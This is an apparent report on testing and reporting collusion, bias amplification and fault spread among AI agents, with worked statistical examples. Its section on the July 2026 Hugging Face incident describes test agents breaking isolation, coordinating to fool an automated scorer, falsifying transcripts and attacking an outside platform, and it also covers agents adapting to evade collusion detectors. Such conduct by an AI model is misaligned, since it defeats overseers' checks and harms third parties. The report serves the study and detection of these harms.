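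The same reader could also make predictions from the three agents' individual explanations. If the reader again gets 14 right, the system-level explanation has added nothing. If the reader gets only 9 right, the difference suggests how much the individual explanations leave out about the interaction. The result would depend on which changes the evaluator chooses, so the evaluator should fix the list in advance and include some changes that would break up collusion, such as adding a seller that undercuts the others.

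None of the experiments discussed so far shows whether an explanation score would get worse as agents began to harm people together. The traffic study by Gyevnár and colleagues comes closest, but it relied on a language model's ratings and did not look at collusion or bias. Shailya and colleagues tested LExT on medical question-answering models one at a time, and Kim and colleagues explained one player at a time. Raza and colleagues did not test their measures, and they left a standard framework for explaining multi-agent systems to future research.

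## How can one test whether a measure captures these harms?

A good measure of harm between agents rises when the harm grows and stays low when agents coordinate harmlessly. An evaluator can check both by testing the measure on systems where the amount of harm is known.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. Reid and colleagues give the example of a coordination test that counts messages expressing agreement. Agents can agree in every message and still work badly together. If the same count were used to test for collusion, it would always be zero for the kettle agents, because they never send messages. The measure would be reliable, meaning that its results are stable, but not valid.

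Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators of generative AI face a problem familiar to social scientists, who have spent decades measuring abstract and disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology. They adapt a framework with four levels, which could look like this for the kettle market:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by a word | All the things people call collusion |
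| Systematised concept | An explicit definition that refers to things one can observe | Prices above the competitive level that sellers maintain by punishing price cuts |
| Measurement instrument | The procedure that produces the numbers | The profit index and a forced price cut |
| Measurement | The result | Δ = 0.7, and rivals undercut for two rounds before returning to £28 |

The framework separates disagreements about the definition, such as whether collusion requires punishment, from disagreements about the instrument, such as whether the competitive price is really £22. Buyers or regulators can join the debate about the definition without knowing any statistics. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, an earlier version of the paper, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) observe that machine-learning researchers appear to jump straight from the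 background concept to the instrument. Even with an explicit definition, the instrument may not match it. Huang and colleagues, for instance, defined collusion in their pricing game partly by punishment but detected it from prices alone.

To check both the definition and the instrument, Wallach and colleagues use seven "lenses", for which they cite Jacobs and Wallach (2021). Applied to a measure of collusion, they lead to these questions:

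- Face validity: does the measure look reasonable to the people who will use it and the people it affects?
- Content validity: does it cover every relevant form of collusion, such as dividing up a market as well as raising prices?
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other measures of collusion?
- Discriminant validity: does it stay low for things that only resemble collusion?
- Predictive validity: does it predict how much buyers will overpay?
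- Hypothesis validity: does it fit what researchers already know, such as that collusion usually weakens as the number of sellers rises?
- Consequential validity: what happens once people act on the measure?

The answers depend on the setting. A profit index may work well in a simulation, where the evaluator knows the demand function, but badly in a real market. Wallach and colleagues advise evaluators to check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) add a separate layer to the evaluation that checks whether its results are valid, reliable and reproducible. They have not yet validated the framework in real deployments.

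For harms between agents, an evaluator can turn these questions into six steps:

1. Define the harm by an outcome that the measure does not use.
2. Plant the harm at several strengths and check that the measure rises.
3. Keep the agents the same and change only their interaction.
4. Include harmless coordination and count the false alarms.
5. Check that the measure predicts harm better than the aggregate score does alone.
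6. Repeat the test with unplanted harm, other models, longer runs and agents that adapt to the measure.

### An outcome that the measure does not use

Suppose one language model reads agents' messages and flags collusion, and a second reads the same messages to decide which runs were really collusive. If 100 runs are collusive and both models miss the same 50, the first will seem to detect every case while missing half of them. This is a realistic danger because the judge panels described earlier often made the same errors.

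The prices buyers paid are a better standard for judging a detector that reads only messages. ColludeBench, a test of covert collusion between agents, includes a similar outcome, consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they did pay. Li and colleagues report that collusion in ColludeBench's markets reduced consumer surplus from 79.3 to zero.

The same standard is much less useful for checking the profit index. Every extra pound the kettle shops earn is a pound buyers lose, so the index and the overcharge rise together by arithmetic. The evaluator would need separate evidence, such as how rivals respond to a forced price cut, to find out whether a high index reflects collusion or a mistake.

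Sometimes a measure can only be checked against human judgement, as when it records whether an agent deliberately hid another agent's error. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing a language-model judge with human annotators on a representative sample, and repeating the comparison whenever the tasks, the models or the links between agents change.

The definition of the outcome also has to specify what counts as one case. If an attacker sends a malicious message to each of ten agents in 100 runs, and exactly one agent obeys in 60 of the runs and none obeys in the other 40, the attack success rate is 60% per run but 6% per agent. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations of multi-agent security and found that 13 calculated an attack success rate, but with different units and definitions of success. They conclude that a rate of 60% in one benchmark may describe a different event from 60% in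 another.

### Planting harm at several strengths

The next step is to create known amounts of harm and see whether the measure follows them. For bias, an evaluator could take the earlier chain of five screening agents, keep group A's pass rate at 95% per stage and lower group B's by a chosen amount:

| Planted gap at each stage | Gap after five stages | Amplification (final gap / planted gap) |
|---|---|---|
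| 0 points | 0 points | Undefined |
| 1 point | 4.0 points | 4.0 |
| 2 points | 7.8 points | 3.9 |
| 4 points | 15.0 points | 3.7 |

As the planted bias increases, the final gap grows but the amplification ratio falls slightly. The ratio is therefore unsuitable for measuring how badly the chain treats group B. Its purpose is to measure how much the chain enlarges a bias. To test whether it does, an evaluator should vary the length of the chain. With a planted gap of 2 points, the ratio rises as it should, from 1.0 for one agent to 2.7 for three and 3.9 for five.

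The harm amplification ratio does worse on a similar check. In *HARP*'s simulated firm, the ratio fell when the attacker corrupted more of the agents that handled transfers, even though the attack did more damage.

Testing only the strongest form of a harm can make a detector look better than it is. In ColludeBench, where collusion left buyers with no surplus, a combined statistical test detected every colluding run and raised no false alarms in 600 audited runs. Colosseum, another collusion test that Li and colleagues describe, studied subtler cases, in which hidden collusion raised the conspirators' advantage by 18.5% over the baseline. A language-model judge could not reliably detect this collusion on its own, so researchers also needed to measure regret, meaning how much worse a decision was than the best one available. The two tests used different detectors and tasks, so the strength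 of the collusion may not explain the whole difference. An evaluator could test the effect of strength by running one detector on agents told to hold the price at £24, £26 and £28, and publishing the detection rate for each.

When testers plant a harm, the detector may learn to recognise signs of the planting rather than the harm itself. If only the colluding agents receive a prompt that mentions competitors' prices, a detector could succeed by finding that phrase. The honest agents should therefore receive a prompt of similar length and wording that tells them to compete.

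### Changing only the interaction

Suppose two kettle sellers both charge £28 in half of their runs and both charge £22 in the rest. An evaluator can pair seller A's log from one run with seller B's log from another run chosen at random. This leaves each seller's record unchanged but removes the connection between the two.

| | Original runs | Re-paired logs |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A's average price | £25 | £25 |
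| Seller B's average price | £25 | £25 |
| Share of runs where both charge £28 | 50% | 25% |
| Average of the lower price | £25 | £23.50 |

Any average over the sellers is the same in both columns. A measure of interaction should differ between them, because a buyer who always picks the cheaper shop pays £3 above the competitive price in the first column and £1.50 in the second. If a measure gives the same value for both, it is probably measuring the individual sellers.

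The method also works for outcome homogenisation. If three employers all reject the same good applicants, shuffling each employer's decisions among comparable applicants doesn't change any employer's rejection rate, but it sharply reduces the share of applicants that all three reject.

Re-pairing has three limits. The evaluator must combine only runs with the same conditions. If wholesale costs were higher in half the runs, prices would move together without any coordination, and shuffling would remove that correlation too. Re-pairing, like mutual information, also detects nothing when the sellers charge £28 in every run. Finally, the re-paired logs do not describe a real market, because seller B never had the chance to respond to seller A's £22.

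The evaluator should change the interaction in live runs, for example by hiding rivals' prices while keeping the same models, prompts and costs. Changing only one thing can be hard. Yang and colleagues note that a new arrangement of agents may simultaneously alter who communicates with whom, who has authority and who can monitor the others. They advise isolating one of these changes where possible and reporting the others where it isn't.

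Most published evaluations lack such a comparison. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, 21 works studied failures that could also happen to a single agent, but only six ran the single-agent version. An overlapping group of 36 works studied effects with no meaningful single-agent version, and only 12 of these varied the relationship between the agents. The works without these comparisons show that groups of agents fail under certain conditions, but not that interaction made the failure more likely.

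### Harmless coordination and false alarms

A detector also should not flag harmless coordination. For the kettle market, a fair test would include runs where wholesale costs rise by £3 and all three sellers raise their prices by £3. For a code reviewer suspected of covering for a partner, it would include runs where the reviewer approves everything because the code is good. Without such cases, a detector that flags agents whenever they act alike could get a perfect score.

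Even a low rate of false alarms is a serious problem when the harm is rare. If s is the share of harmful runs that a detector flags (its sensitivity), f is the share of harmless runs that it flags and p is the share of all runs that are harmful, then

share of alarms that are right = sp / [sp + f(1 − p)].

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common collusion is, so evaluators shouldn't carry that figure over from a benchmark to real use. If 100 of 10,000 runs are collusive, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 90 of the collusive runs and 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. In a benchmark where half the runs are collusive, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

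Improving the detector's sensitivity hardly helps. If it caught all 100 collusive runs, 17% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise the share of correct alarms to 65%.

A second test can achieve something similar. If the evaluator follows up all 585 alarms with a forced price cut that has the same two error rates, it will confirm 81 collusive runs and about 25 harmless ones, so 77% of the confirmed alarms will be right. However, the two tests together miss 19 of the 100 collusive runs, while the first alone misses 10. The calculation assumes that the two tests make independent errors, so using two language-model judges that read the same messages would probably help much less.

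Li and colleagues report that in AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks between agents, audits of final outputs alone missed 41.7% of violations. Leaks are easier to define than collusion, but the result shows how much detection can depend on which channels an evaluator examines. None of the nine multi-agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues describe tests bias amplification, so they don't provide error rates for bias detectors.

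### Adding to the aggregate score

A measure can be valid and still be redundant, if it detects only the runs that the aggregate score has already flagged. To test for this, the evaluator can sort new runs by both results and compare the rates of harm. Here is an invented example with 1,000 runs:

| Aggregate score | Interaction measure | Runs | Harmful runs | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
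| Pass | Low | 700 | 21 | 3% |
| Pass | High | 100 | 59 | 59% |
| Fail | Low | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| Fail | High | 50 | 25 | 50% |

The aggregate score has some value, since 10% of the runs that pass are harmful, compared with 20% of those that fail. But among the runs that pass, the interaction measure separates a group in which 3% of runs are harmful from one in which 59% are. If the rate were 10% in both groups, the measure would add nothing to the score for these runs. The evaluator should fix the thresholds before looking at the runs, because almost any measure can appear useful if someone chooses its threshold afterwards.

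The choice of aggregate score affects this comparison, because models rank very differently on current safety tests. In a May 2026 analysis, Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks: AgentHarm for harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent for hidden instructions in the material that agents read, and ODCV-Bench for agents that break rules to reach a target. The table shows the share of unsafe results for three of the models.

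| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 67% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. A composite index could rank it first or last, depending on the weight given to each benchmark.

Li and colleagues measure the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every item has the same average rank. W was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94. Four unrelated rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average, so these benchmarks agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

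This result is a good reason not to combine the four scores, but it is weaker evidence that any of the benchmarks is invalid. The benchmarks test different dangers, and a model that refuses criminal requests may still follow a hidden instruction. The two benchmarks for hidden instructions should agree, but InjecAgent could hardly rank the models because ten of the eleven with complete results scored zero on it and the other scored 2%. Within AgentDojo, the rankings from four work settings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92.

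GPT-5.4 also graded the AgentHarm answers, including its own. ODCV-Bench reduces the problem of self-grading by using four judges and excluding any judge from the same family as the model under test.

None of the four benchmarks tests groups of agents, so this analysis cannot show whether two tests of collusion would agree with each other. Comparing two such tests would be a more direct check of convergent validity.

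### Harm that is too rare to appear

If the agents never collude in 300 test runs, an evaluator might conclude that they don't collude. But if collusion occurs in 1% of runs, the probability of seeing none in 300 independent runs is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%.

If an evaluator finds no collusion in 300 test runs, they can rule out only rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. A company that performs 10,000 runs a month could still have 100 that involve collusion. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without collusion.

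The same calculation applies to false alarms. If half of ColludeBench's 600 runs were honest, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, even with no false alarms among them. Where 1% of runs are collusive, about half of the alarms from a detector with that rate would be false, even if it caught every collusive run.

These limits hold only for conditions like those in the test. Three hundred runs with one prompt are weak evidence of what will happen with another, and Reid and colleagues warn that small changes in wording or tools can change how a group behaves. They recommend trying several wordings with the same meaning. To find rare failures, they prefer stressing the group deliberately to repeating normal conditions many times. For example, testers can add a faulty agent or cut off communication.

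They also suggest multiplying a simulation's failure rate by a safety factor to account for differences between the simulation and real use. If 2% of simulated runs fail and the factor is 5, a company should plan for a 10% failure rate. This doesn't work if no simulated runs failed, because the result is still zero. The company could instead multiply the upper limit on the failure rate, which would be 1% after 300 runs without a failure, and plan for 5%.

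### Staged testing

Reid and colleagues list several omissions in simulations that could hide harm between agents. A simulation may be too short for agents to adapt to one another, give them fewer tools than they will have in practice, or present tidy information when real information is messy. Adding detail can help, but it also makes the simulation harder to match to a particular workplace.

Their report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, therefore recommends four stages of testing:

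1. Simple simulations of problems such as sharing a resource or coordinating a task.
2. Sandboxed tests with realistic constraints but no contact with the outside world.
3. A small pilot with real users, extra safeguards and more human oversight.
4. Full deployment with monitoring for both known and unknown failures.

The results at each stage should be consistent with earlier results. If a collusion measure stays low in the sandbox but rises in the pilot, the company should find out why before going further. Comparing the stages also tests the measure itself, because it shows whether the earlier results predicted the later ones.

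The pilot can mislead in the other direction. If a person must approve every price change, the kettle agents can't match each other's prices within minutes, and collusion might appear only after the company removes that check. Reid and colleagues note that close oversight in a pilot can hide coordination problems.

Their advice is for organisations that, unlike a kettle shop, control all the agents involved. They present it as guidance for a young field without established standards.

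### Unplanted harm and agents that adapt

A measure that works on planted harm may still fail on harm that develops on its own. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* could provide material for testing this. It describes about 18,000 public posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a timed web-research task and used an old German wiki to share answers, although they weren't supposed to be able to write to the internet.

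Anyone can download the posts and check whether a detector flags them. But the posts don't include the agents' private reasoning, and they all come from coordinating agents, so an evaluator can't use them to measure how often the detector would flag innocent agents. That would require comparable records from agents that worked alone.

Tests over longer periods are also scarce. Li and colleagues found no agent benchmark that systematically measures how safety changes over extended use, and recommend testing each agent over at least ten sessions. The group of agents also rarely changes during a test. It was fixed in 42 of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, and the other two allowed only limited additions under one administrator. A measure that works for three permanent kettle sellers might fail in a market where sellers join and leave.

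Agents may also change their behaviour in response to the measure. Suppose a marketplace penalises sellers whose prices are identical. Agents that learn from their profits might settle on £27.90, £28.00 and £28.10, which would satisfy the rule and save buyers almost nothing. An evaluator can test for this by letting agents learn under the penalty and then comparing the measure with the overcharge. If the measure falls and the overcharge doesn't, the agents have learned to avoid detection without competing. This is another reason to define the harm by an outcome that the measure doesn't use.

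### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

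Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They worked together to find a general way to fool the automated scorer, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

Nobody deliberately introduced this coordination, so it is a useful outside case for testing the measures in the earlier sections. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, and we are inferring from their account what each measure could have detected.

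Task scores for individual agents would probably have revealed little. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer, so most of those with impossible tasks would have failed. Some agents risked failing their own task to gain information for the others. A low score could therefore mean that an agent was incapable, unlucky or helping the group.

A count of contacts between agents would have been far more informative, because there should have been none. Within hours of the first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. The attack began on 11 July, so an alarm based on this count could have come more than two days earlier. However, someone would have had to monitor the shared internal service that the agents used to exchange messages, which was not designed for conversation.

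Measures of dependence could also have detected the change. Agents with different tasks should mostly do different things, yet hundreds of them attacked the same outside target on 11 July. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. Similar behaviour would have been weaker evidence of dependence without a comparison group of properly isolated copies, because those copies might also all have tried to cheat.

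As in the kettle market, the harm amplification ratio would have been undefined. Tracing who influenced whom would have worked better. Of 30 agents whose records were sampled at random, nine had at some point received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. Someone who investigated only the agents that touched Hugging Face might have missed the coordinating agent's role.

The agents openly mentioned the coordination in their written reasoning. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent's line, "We should obey collective". But a reviewer who read only a few transcripts might still have missed the coordination. If OpenAI had started 30,000 agents, for example, the 1,200 participants would have been 4% of them, and a random sample of ten transcripts would have included no participants about two times in three.

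A rise in a measure is of little use if the people who see it mistake it for a technical fault. The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI’s agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* (2026) reports that the agents' activity caused an outage of the shared service before the attack. OpenAI's researchers investigated, repaired the service and cleared the agents' message board, and then the tests resumed. The company acknowledges that the researchers failed to grasp the broader implications.

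To examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have. Their classifier found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, but it missed several cases that the investigators knew about. These agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human readers, but such falsification could distort any measure that treats a trace as a complete and honest record.

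The results also depended on the definition. Using a strict classifier, the investigators estimated that at least 20% of agents had shown interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were about 50%.

The transcripts came only from agents that had used the message board. An evaluator could use them to test whether a detector flags the coordination, but would also need transcripts from the isolated agents to measure its false alarm rate.

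## What should be reported in place of one number?

A company should report separate results for its agents, for the links between them and for the whole system. It should also set a limit for each harm, so that a good result on one can't offset a breach on another. If a harm is rare but severe, the report needs to describe the worst runs as well as the average. Measures of systemic risk from finance could provide more information, but they require a lot of data.

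### Results for agents, links and the whole system

*TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests multi-agent systems for 20 types of risk in three tiers. Eight are risks from single agents, such as inventing facts. Six are risks in messages between agents, such as one agent impersonating another. The last six are risks to the whole system, such as group hallucination, in which agents confirm one another's invented facts. A language model judges whether the system passes each test.

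The researchers generated 300 systems for seven kinds of work and attacked them all. The table gives pass rates for four of the seven kinds and the average for all seven.

| Type of system | Agents | Links | Whole system | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 9.4% | 13.2% | 2.1% | 8.3% |
| Logistics | 4.7% | 17.7% | 3.5% | 8.2% |
| Research | 9.4% | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| Question answering | 9.2% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
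| All seven types | 6.8% | 13.2% | 1.3% | 7.1% |

Research systems did better overall than question-answering systems, even though they passed none of the system-level tests. The overall figures match an average in which every type of risk counts equally. In such an average, single-agent risks get 40% of the weight and system-level risks get 30%, only because the list contains eight single-agent types and six system-level types.

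Another case study shows more directly why the tiers should be reported separately. A research assistant made of several agents passed six of eight tests for single-agent hallucination but none of six tests for group hallucination. With only six tests, a system with a true pass rate of 39% would still fail all of them about 5% of the time, so a report should give the number of tests next to every percentage.

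The low pass rates come from deliberate attacks on automatically generated systems, so they don't measure how often such systems fail in ordinary use. Tests that almost every system fails also do little to distinguish better designs from worse ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their language-model judge needs systematic study. None of their 20 risk types specifically covers price collusion or bias between groups, although evaluators can add new types.

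Averages can hide problems within a tier, too. If nine agents pass 95% of their tests and a tenth passes 15%, the average for the agent tier is 87%. Reporting the scores of the worst agent and the worst link next to each average exposes these problems with little extra work.

Testing links can require far more work than testing agents. Five agents that can all message one another have 20 one-way links, and 20 agents have 380. With ten tests for each type of risk, 20 agents would need 1,600 single-agent tests and 22,800 link tests. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2026 framework that the computing needed to test a whole system can become prohibitive, partly because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so evaluators have to repeat each run. But in consultations with industry, they found that companies still rarely design agents to coordinate with one another. Many companies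 could therefore start by testing a few links that carry money, permissions or personal data.

### A limit for each harm

Even when results are reported separately, a manager can excuse a bad result by pointing to good ones unless each result has a limit. For example, if a company limits the gap between groups to 5 percentage points and a hiring system exceeds it, the company doesn't release the system, however accurate or cheap it is. Managers can still rank the systems that meet every limit.

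Raza, Radwan and colleagues use a few limits of this kind in their unified evaluation framework, which grades systems from 0 to 4 on eight dimensions, including safety, fairness and human oversight. If 20% or more of a system's actions are unsafe, its safety grade is 0, regardless of its other safety results. If its score for seeking human confirmation is below 0.80, its oversight grade can't exceed 1.

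These limits would be far too lenient for some uses. For example, an agent could send 19% of payments to the wrong account without triggering the safety limit. None of the eight dimensions specifically covers interaction between agents, so a company would have to add limits for collusion or the spread of faults.

More limits mean more false alarms. Suppose a harmless system has a 5% chance of breaching each of ten limits through bad luck. If the ten results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

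1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

Cutting the chance of a false alarm to 0.5% for each limit brings the total back to about 5%. But the company would then need about 74% more runs for each test to keep a 90% chance of detecting the same real harm. Repeating only the test that breached its limit, using new data, would take fewer runs. A harmless system would have about a 2.5% chance of breaching any one of the ten limits twice, although the second test would also miss some real harms.

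### The worst runs

An average can make a constant small harm look the same as a rare large one. Suppose an evaluator simulates two kettle markets 1,000 times each. In market A, buyers overpay by 24p in every run. In market B, they pay the competitive price in 960 runs, but in the other 40 the agents collude and buyers overpay by £6.

Financial firms use two measures that can help here. Value-at-risk (VaR) at the 95% level is the loss that 95% of outcomes do not exceed. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes.

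| | Average overcharge | 95% VaR | Expected shortfall, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market A | £0.24 | £0.24 | £0.24 |
| Market B | £0.24 | £0 | £4.80 |

VaR makes market B look safer because collusion occurs in fewer than 5% of its runs. Expected shortfall captures the collusion because it averages the 50 worst runs, which include all 40 collusive ones. This makes it the better choice for rare harms, but it relies on few observations. With only 100 runs, it would average just five.

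*Agentic Trading* (2026), a paper on language-model traders, points out that both measures also assume that the distribution of losses is stable and that the evaluator knows how losses are correlated. These assumptions can fail when agents adapt to one another or when a company replaces its model.

Expected shortfall is especially useful when many agents share a model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) show mathematically that expected shortfall then cannot fall below a certain level, however many agents a company adds.

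Suppose a bank has 1,000 agents that all run on the same model. In 2% of months, a flaw in the model makes all of them fail. In other months, each agent has an independent 1% chance of failing. On average, 3% of agents fail per month, but in the worst 5% of months the average is 41%. If the agents failed independently at the same average rate, the average for those worst months would be about 4%. Adding agents would bring that 4% closer to 3%, but with the shared model the average for the worst months would stay at about 41%.

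Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative parameters and call calibration with real data the central open problem. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) offers some evidence about current models from a trading experiment, in which seven language models responded to 64 market scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's behaviour attributable to a gap between an asset's price and its underlying value. The remaining behaviour was more correlated among more capable models. Seven models are a small sample, but the judge panels described earlier showed the same pattern.

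A company may never see a shared failure during testing, so its report should also state how many of its agents depend on each model.

### CoVaR and what it would take to use it

Expected shortfall for a whole system doesn't show whose trouble tends to accompany the largest losses. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, developed a measure of this for banks and other financial firms. CoVaR is the VaR of the whole financial system given that one institution is in distress. The main measure is the change from that institution's normal state:

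ΔCoVaR = system VaR when the institution is in distress − system VaR when the institution is in its median state.

Suppose a company simulates 2,000 days of work by 20 purchasing agents. Agents A and B each lose £10,000 or more on their worst 100 days.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own 95% VaR | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| System's 95% VaR on the agent's typical days | £45,000 | £40,000 |
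| System's 95% VaR on the agent's worst 100 days (CoVaR) | £55,000 | £400,000 |
| ΔCoVaR | £10,000 | £360,000 |

An evaluator who tested the agents separately would rate them equally risky. Regulation based on each firm's own risk can likewise overlook how that risk is connected to other firms' risk, which is why Liberty Street Economics (2011), a blog of the New York Fed, presents ΔCoVaR as a complement to VaR.

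To calculate ΔCoVaR for agents, an evaluator would have to make several choices that financial data largely settle for banks:

| Choice | For financial firms | For agents |
|---|---|---|
| Member | A listed firm | One agent, or all agents on the same model |
| Loss | Loss on the firm's shares | Money lost, wrong decisions or leaked records |
| Whole system | All the firms in the data | One company's agents, or everyone their decisions affect |
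| Distress | A loss at or beyond the firm's own VaR | The agent's worst 5% of runs, or runs with a planted fault |
| Period | One week | Long enough for a fault to spread |

The definition of distress matters a lot. Adrian and Brunnermeier define it relative to each firm's own range of losses. A fixed loss would be a more extreme event for a cautious firm, which could make that firm look more dangerous than a reckless one. Their ΔCoVaR uses a loss exactly equal to the firm's VaR. *On dependence consistency of CoVaR and some other systemic risk measures* (2012) finds that this version can fail to detect systemic risk when that risk is most pronounced. The purchasing example avoids the problem by including every loss at or beyond the VaR.

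A bigger obstacle for agents is the lack of data. Of the 2,000 simulated days, only 100 are among agent B's worst, and only five of those have a system loss above £400,000. Adrian and Brunnermeier had weekly share prices from 1971 to 2013, and they could forecast a firm's ΔCoVaR from its size, debt and other characteristics. Their forecast from the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that firms showed in the 2007–09 crisis. A similar forecast for agents might use their permissions, links and shared models, but someone would first have to collect a long record of failures.

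ΔCoVaR also doesn't identify causes. Agent B's bad days may coincide with large losses because its errors spread, or because all 20 agents run on a model that failed that day. If the shared model is the cause, replacing B would achieve little. Planting a fault in B and rerunning the system would help distinguish between these explanations.

Like mutual information, ΔCoVaR is zero for steady collusion, because the buyers' loss never varies. CoVaR is better suited to faults that spread and shared failures in large groups of agents. Most companies would learn more from measuring expected shortfall and planting a few faults.

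### An example report for a hiring system

Suppose a company screens job applicants with a chain of five agents. Before testing, it sets a limit for each harm and decides how to apply it. If the whole 95% interval for a result is below the limit, the system passes. If the whole interval is above, the company doesn't release the system. If the interval contains the limit, the company runs more tests. With invented figures, the report might look like this:

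| Harm | Measure | Baseline | Result (95% interval) | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias across the chain | Gap in pass rates between equally qualified groups | One agent alone: 2.0 points | 7.8 points (5.6–10.0) | 5 points | Don't release |
| Deference to a wrong majority | Correct decisions that the last agent reverses after wrong advice | Errors without advice: 2% | 6% (3.5–10.2%) | 10% | Test 200 more cases |
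| Spread of a fault | Planted false claims that change the final decision | Changes between two clean runs: 0.3% | 1% (0.3–2.9%) | 5% | None |
| Unusually bad batches | Rejections per 100 qualified applicants, worst 5% of 1,000 batches | Independent errors: 36 | 38 (37–39) | 45 | None |
| Rejection by every employer | Qualified applicants whom all three large local employers reject | Product of the three rejection rates | Not measured | 5% | Propose a joint test |

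The company holds the system back because of bias, even though two other results are well within their limits. The deference result is unresolved because its interval barely includes 10%. If the rate is still 6% after 400 cases instead of 200, the interval will shrink to 4.1–8.8% and the system will pass that test.

Without the baselines, readers could mistake a high rejection count for a shared failure. Independent errors would lead the chain to reject 36 of 100 qualified applicants in the worst batches, so 38 rejections are little evidence of a shared failure. The chain rejects too many qualified applicants in general, which is a separate problem.

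The final row stays in the report because a missing result differs from a result of zero. Raza, Radwan and colleagues likewise mark a dimension as not applicable when they have no suitable test for it. A kettle seller's report would have other rows, such as the overcharge per kettle and the rivals' response to a forced price cut.

A longer report gives a company more chances to pick flattering results. The company could test 20 harms and publish only the ten best results, or pick whichever baseline makes the chain's bias look smallest. Raza, Radwan and colleagues require anyone who combines their grades into one score to declare the weights before scoring and keep a record of them. The same rule should apply to measures, baselines and limits, and someone outside the company should hold a copy of the original list.

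Comparing two companies is also harder if each chooses its own measures. A common scale, such as the grades from 0 to 4, helps, but an applicant can't tell from a grade of 2 for fairness how large the gap is. Reid and colleagues recommend measuring an agent against the company's own internal baseline, because an external benchmark can become outdated as other agents in the market change. This makes it easier for a company to notice changes in its agent, but harder for anyone else to compare that agent with a competitor's. A reasonable compromise is to report a short set of common tests with results in their original units, followed by measures specific to the deployment.

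### What current guidance asks for

Raza, Radwan and colleagues reviewed the risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, along with international standards and the EU's AI Act. The EU rules include duties on documentation, adversarial testing and incident reporting, with additional requirements for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. But they found that such frameworks typically don't prescribe a unified set of metrics that covers multi-agent systems. A company can follow them and still have to choose its own measures, baselines and limits for harms between agents.

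The framework that Reid and colleagues prepared for the Australian government in August 2026 is more specific about interaction. It advises organisations to test the assembled system as they will deploy it, over many rounds, to introduce faults where agents hand over work, and to measure whether the system contains, amplifies or recovers from each fault. The framework offers possible controls and leaves each organisation to decide which ones its risks justify.

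Companies may also misjudge which agents belong to their system. A shop might think it controls every agent in its customer-service system, but when a customer uses an AI agent to contact the shop, the system includes an agent that the shop has never tested and can't inspect.

Reid and colleagues suggest that when several organisations share a platform, their agreement should require joint tests in a shared environment. A company without access to such tests can simulate other companies' agents instead, though the results are less reliable. An open market may have no platform operator to organise joint tests.

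Collusion is particularly difficult to report because the companies that deploy the agents usually benefit from it, while consumers pay more. A seller has little reason to look for an overcharge that raises its own profit, or to publish what it finds. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that marketplaces make monitoring compulsory for all sellers, and that the operator look for synchronised price changes across them. The operator can see every seller's prices, but it may also profit from higher prices if it earns a commission on each sale. That is a reason to give a regulator or an independent auditor access to the same data.
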